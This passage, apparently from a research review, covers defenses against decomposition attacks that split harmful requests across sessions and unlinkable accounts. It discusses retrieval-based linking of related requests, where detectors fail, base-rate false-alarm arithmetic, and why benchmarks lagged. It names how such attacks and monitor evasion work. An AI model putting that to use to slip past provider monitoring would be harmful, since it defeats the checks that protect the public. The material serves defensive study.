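The advantage was larger when attackers hid among harmless requests. In one test, 1 in 400 of an attacker's prompts was harmful, and the researchers set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases. Only 0.4% of the prompts flagged by the single-prompt detector were harmful. The detector that judged histories did better, but only 18% of the users it flagged were attackers, so most were innocent. The two percentages aren't fully comparable because one is a share of prompts and the other a share of users.

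### Finding related requests

Liao and colleagues developed a defense for attackers who start a new session for each question. It works in three steps:

1. The company stores past requests in a searchable collection.
2. When a new request arrives, a small model finds the stored requests most likely to belong to the same project.
3. A second model reads the new request with the related ones, infers what the user is trying to do and decides whether it is harmful.

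The second step is difficult because parts of one project may have little in common. In the researchers' harmless example, someone building a robot asks about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. An ordinary search tool looks for similar topics, so it might return other questions about batteries. The researchers therefore trained their search model on groups of questions that came from the same project.

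The second model, Llama 3.1 8B, recognized 49.5% of the harmful cases when it saw one related request and 76.5% when it saw five. With five, about 91% of the cases it flagged were harmful. If half the test cases were harmful, these figures would imply that it also flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. Harmful projects are much rarer in a real service, so false alarms would make up a larger share of what it flagged there.

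In another test, the researchers mixed the parts of each project with 50,000 real user requests. The top search result came from the right project 95.7% of the time. When they added requests on similar subjects from other projects, that rate fell to 77.2%. Harmful projects were harder to match than harmless ones. With the most distracting additions, the search models they compared found the right project for 51% to 62% of the harmful requests.

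Such a defense would require a company to keep and search sensitive conversations, and it could mistake an honest user's unrelated questions for parts of a plot and block that user. Liao and colleagues present it as a way to choose cases for closer inspection, not as a finished product.

Attackers' use of multiple accounts is the hardest part of the problem. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if attackers can retry through identities the service can't link, no defense relying only on its record of requests can both reliably stop them and rarely block honest users.

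Brown and colleagues point out that changing accounts still takes attackers time and money, especially if a company verifies identities or payment methods. Creating many accounts can itself look suspicious. But stricter identity checks would affect every honest user who wants to stay anonymous.

### Why accurate detectors still raise mostly false alarms

Attackers are rare, which causes the same problem here as in McHugh's intrusion detection example. Suppose a service has 1 million accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

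| Accounts | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged accounts are malicious, or about 0.9%. If the company banned them all, it would lose about 111 honest customers for every attacker it stopped. One person spending ten minutes on each account would need 42 weeks to review them all, at 40 hours a week.

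For half of its alarms to be correct, the company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009%. Pramod and colleagues measured how many attacks their monitors caught when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At a 10% rate, this service would have almost 100,000 false alarms.

Adding a second check can help. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, both checks will flag only 81 malicious accounts and about 100 honest ones, which a human team could easily review. In practice the two checks would probably share some mistakes, because both may flag a biologist who studies dangerous viruses. A company can also tolerate more false alarms if a flag leads to an extra question about the user's purpose instead of a ban.

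### Explaining the delay

A missing category explains only part of the delay. The audit by Iyer and colleagues shows how a grid can hide a threat, and a benchmark designer who used it to find gaps would miss multi-turn and split attacks. But researchers had named these attacks before most of the tests for them existed. In 2026 alone, at least four papers introduced benchmarks or defenses for split tasks, though the grid published that May still had no axis for the number of requests. Researchers evidently could work on the problem before a standard taxonomy included it.

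The difficulty of building and running these tests explains more of the gap. Brown and colleagues had to discard about 99% of their generated questions to find ones that models refused and that weaker models couldn't answer. Kothamasu and colleagues wrote 101 task templates by hand. Because each task needs a fresh copy of the environment, testing one model on just the whole tasks takes about 15 hours.

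Researchers also had some reason to work on single harmful prompts first. *SafeDialBench* (2025) attributes the move to multi-turn attacks mainly to models getting better at refusing such prompts. The BSD results fit this account, since splitting offered little advantage on models that were vulnerable to simpler methods. While simpler methods worked on most models, better refusals probably prevented more harm than better monitoring of histories would have.

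Privacy kept researchers from the logs they needed to study real split misuse. Companies have logs, but keeping and searching them creates risks for users. At least one company, Anthropic, did so anyway. In 2024, before Brown and colleagues published their benchmark, it described Clio, a system that groups similar conversations and can reveal coordinated abuse. Brown and colleagues note that Clio had no published measurements of how well it worked. A count of public benchmarks would miss this kind of defense.

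Multi-turn misuse no longer seems neglected, and the delay there was short. For projects split across sessions, a benchmark that tested both the attack and its detection came about two years after Glukhov and colleagues made their argument in 2023, and several competing defenses followed about a year later. That work probably should have started sooner, because the weakness was already known and companies were increasingly relying on refusals. Use in products may lag further behind, since Sun and colleagues write that most language model services still judge only the current request.

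Attacks spread across several companies' models remain much less studied. All the stateful defenses described above rely on one provider holding the records. Detecting these attacks might require the companies to compare what their users ask, which would reduce users' privacy far more than any defense tested so far.
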